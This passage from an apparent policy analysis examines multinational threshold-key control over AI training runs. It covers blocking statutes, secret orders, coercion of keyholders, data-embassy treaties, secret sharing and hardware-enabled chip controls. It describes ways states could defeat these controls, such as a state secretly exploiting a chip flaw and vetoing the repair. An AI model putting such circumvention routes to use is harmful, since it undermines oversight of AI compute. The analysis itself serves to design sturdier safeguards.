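If A demanded approval before the review was complete, the keyholder could cite a duty that applied equally to requests from B's own ministries. The law would help less after the review. If the keyholder found that a run met every formal requirement but still thought it dangerous, they would again have to refuse without legal support, unless the law left the final judgment to them. The law would also not help a keyholder resist an order from A to refuse a safe run.

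### A conflict created on purpose

An operator who spreads keys around the world to exploit blocking statutes has "courted" the legal impediment, in the US Supreme Court's phrase, and a judge may treat the resulting refusal as bad faith.

The operator can reply that shared control has an ordinary safety purpose, just as banks often require two employees to open a vault. Keyholders in several countries protect a site against a corrupt employee, a thief and a takeover by any single government, including B's. This defence is more convincing if the operator chose the keyholders for their expertise and would keep the same arrangement if B repealed its statute, and much less convincing if every keyholder outside A lives in a country with a strong blocking statute.

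Telling A's regulators about the arrangement in advance would help, but perhaps not much, since early disclosure did not save Deloitte's Chinese firm.

A's consent would be a better answer. If A signed a treaty that created the shared keys, its courts would find it hard to call them a trick. Forethought argues that the United States might accept such limits in return for shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. A private operator cannot offer A nearly as much.

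### Secret orders

Blocking statutes work best when the home government knows about the foreign demand, and the French and EU laws require companies to report it. If A's order is secret, as Britain's order to Apple was, telling anyone may be an offence in A. The keyholder then can't get help from B without risking a second punishment in A.

The best defence is a technical delay. The site's machines could be set to start a run only after the approvals had spent, say, 72 hours in a log that every keyholder could read, and anyone could withdraw during that time. A could still force someone to approve in secret, but it could not start a secret run, and the other keyholders would have three days to ask questions.

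The machines must be unable to start without the log. It isn't enough for keyholders to promise to maintain it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that it is easy to prove someone signed an update by showing the signature. Proving that nobody signed one would probably require evidence from every device that contains the private key.

A log also does not show why a keyholder approved. Each keyholder could add a statement that no government had ordered the approval, on the theory that courts can order silence more easily than a lie. It is uncertain how far courts would respect that distinction. The log is least useful against a secret order to refuse, because the keyholder does nothing the log could record. The operator could require written reasons for every refusal, but a frightened keyholder could make them up.

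### Families, property and travel

A can also put pressure on a keyholder without ordering them to approve anything, for example by cancelling a visa, freezing a bank account or questioning relatives who live in A. The arrest of Facebook's vice-president in São Paulo shows that a state may detain someone who could not have complied. B's blocking statute does not stop any of this, and it adds the risk that B will penalize the keyholder for giving in.

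An operator can choose keyholders with few ties to A and keep their names secret, although secrecy makes it harder for the public to hold them to account. The operator can also let keyholders cancel their keys when threatened, so that A gains nothing by continuing the threat.

If one of the three keyholders outside A cancels, four keys remain and the threshold is still three, so a veto takes only 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 keys, which A already has. A state in A's position could therefore stop a run by frightening a single foreign keyholder into cancelling.

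The operator needs to appoint, in advance, reserve keyholders outside A who can take over quickly. If the four remaining keyholders had to elect a replacement with at least three votes, A's two could block the election. The reserves would be targets too, but A would have to identify and frighten several people instead of one.

B could offer to compensate keyholders for property they lose in A and to let their relatives settle in B. This might do more than a heavier penalty to help a frightened keyholder refuse A's demands. It would also make keyholders more dependent on B's government, which matters if B wants to influence them itself.

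### When the home state gives the order

B's statute forbids keyholders to obey A, but not to obey B's own government. That government may want a dangerous run as much as A does, and it can order its keyholders to approve the run, much as the Swiss regulator ordered UBS to name its American clients.

The threshold is a better protection here than any statute. B has two of the five keys and the threshold is three, so B cannot authorise or veto a run alone, and changing its law would not give it another key. B could also promise not to give keyholders orders without a judge's consent. That would offer some protection in ordinary times, but a court might allow an exception in an emergency, as Switzerland's highest court did over UBS.

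The arrangement fails if two governments agree, because any two of the three have enough keys. This is a serious weakness, since the disputes over UBS, SWIFT and the Chinese audit papers all ended in agreements between governments. If five states held one key each, A would have to persuade two other governments.

A keyholder who is a citizen of one country, lives in a second and works for a company in a third may be exposed to compulsion by three governments, even if the operator appointed that person to weaken the home state's influence.

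### Data embassies

A host state can promise by treaty not to use its power over a site. In June 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement, for a "data embassy", a data centre in Luxembourg that holds Estonian government data. Diplomatic law already protected embassies, but according to Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, Estonia did not want to be the first to test in court whether the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations covered its servers. Monaco opened an e-embassy in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

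The Luxembourg parliament printed the text of the Estonian agreement in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017). Its main protections are:

- Luxembourg officials may not enter the premises without the approval of Estonia's representative, though the treaty presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency.
- Estonia's equipment has immunity from "every form of legal process", and nobody may search or seize the data.
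- Three arbitrators decide any dispute that the two governments cannot settle.
- Either government can end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice.

These promises are stronger than a blocking statute. A home government can often lift a statutory block by order, whereas Luxembourg would have to wait two years or break a treaty with another EU member. No Luxembourg bailiff could lawfully take a signing device that a keyholder kept inside such a site.

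The keyholder would have less protection than the device. The memorandum accompanying the agreement says the agreement gives no privileges or immunities to individuals. The agreement binds only Luxembourg and Estonia, so A could still threaten the keyholder's relatives or employer. It covers equipment that Estonia owns, in premises that Estonia's representative controls. A private developer that wanted this immunity would have to persuade a government to own the equipment, and that government could then decide how to use it.

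Saudi Arabia has proposed something similar for commercial customers. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, describes three types of hub, each a data centre or part of one, where foreign law would apply. According to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*, a private hub would hold only a foreign government's data. An extended hub would let a data centre operator add services under an arrangement with that government. A private company would run a virtual hub for its own customers.

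A virtual hub could make things worse for someone trying to escape A's orders. Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law* explains that the law of the state where the customer lives or is incorporated would govern the data, and that state's authorities would have the power to investigate and enforce it. If an American laboratory rented a virtual hub in Riyadh, its data there would fall under American jurisdiction. The draft protects customers against Saudi law, which is useful for a foreign bank or ministry, but it does not protect them against their own government.

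Saudi protection could also end much sooner than Luxembourg's. The Council of Ministers could cancel an arrangement on grounds of national security or sovereignty, and a virtual hub might then keep its privileges for only 120 days. A training run could easily last longer.

CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* says that the government has not enacted the draft, and there was no public sign of its adoption by early December 2026. Bahrain already has a law that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own rules in designated cloud centres, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). The same report recommends that host countries permit end-to-end encryption without intermediary keys, so customers would not have to rely on legal promises alone.

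### Keys that no holder can use alone

An operator can also design the key so that A can't use what a single keyholder has, even if the keyholder surrenders all of it. The usual method is secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. To set a threshold of three keyholders, the operator hides the secret *s* in a curve, *f*(*x*) = *s* + *bx* + *cx*², chooses *b* and *c* at random, and gives each keyholder one point on it. Any three points determine the curve, and therefore *s*. In the finite arithmetic that cryptographers use, two points leave every possible value of *s* equally likely.

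Simple secret sharing is vulnerable when three keyholders combine their points, because the whole secret then appears on one machine. Threshold signatures avoid this. Each keyholder uses their share to compute part of the approval, and the parts combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key. But many of these schemes do not show which keyholders took part, which would make the public log less useful. Sastry and colleagues suggest that every party add a separate signature, which does show who took part.

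Both methods protect well against disclosure demands. A keyholder can truthfully tell a judge that their share alone does not open the system, much as WhatsApp told Brazilian judges that it did not have the messages. This protection does not depend on B's law, and B's government cannot waive it. Both methods protect less well against action demands, because the judge can order the keyholder to contribute their part of the approval, and the keyholder is able to do so. One keyholder's compliance is not enough to carry out the action, but sharing the key does not excuse them from obeying the order.

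A shared key also cannot control machines that will run without it. An operator can already encrypt a finished model's weights and split the decryption key among five people, so that A would need three of them to run the model on any machine. But if A seized the site, it could install ordinary software and train a new model from random numbers, without needing the locked weights.

To prevent that, the chips would have to check for approvals. Ansari cites an estimate that hardware controls on AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Even then, he recommends designs that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because no chip is likely to resist a determined state completely.

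Shared control of the chips' software creates a further risk. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a state that secretly finds a flaw in the security processor and uses it to escape the rules. If that state can also block updates, it can refuse to sign the repair and remain the only one free to train what it likes. With five keys and a threshold of four for updates, A could do this with its two keys. A threshold of three would remove that veto, but A could then force through a harmful update with just one other keyholder's support.
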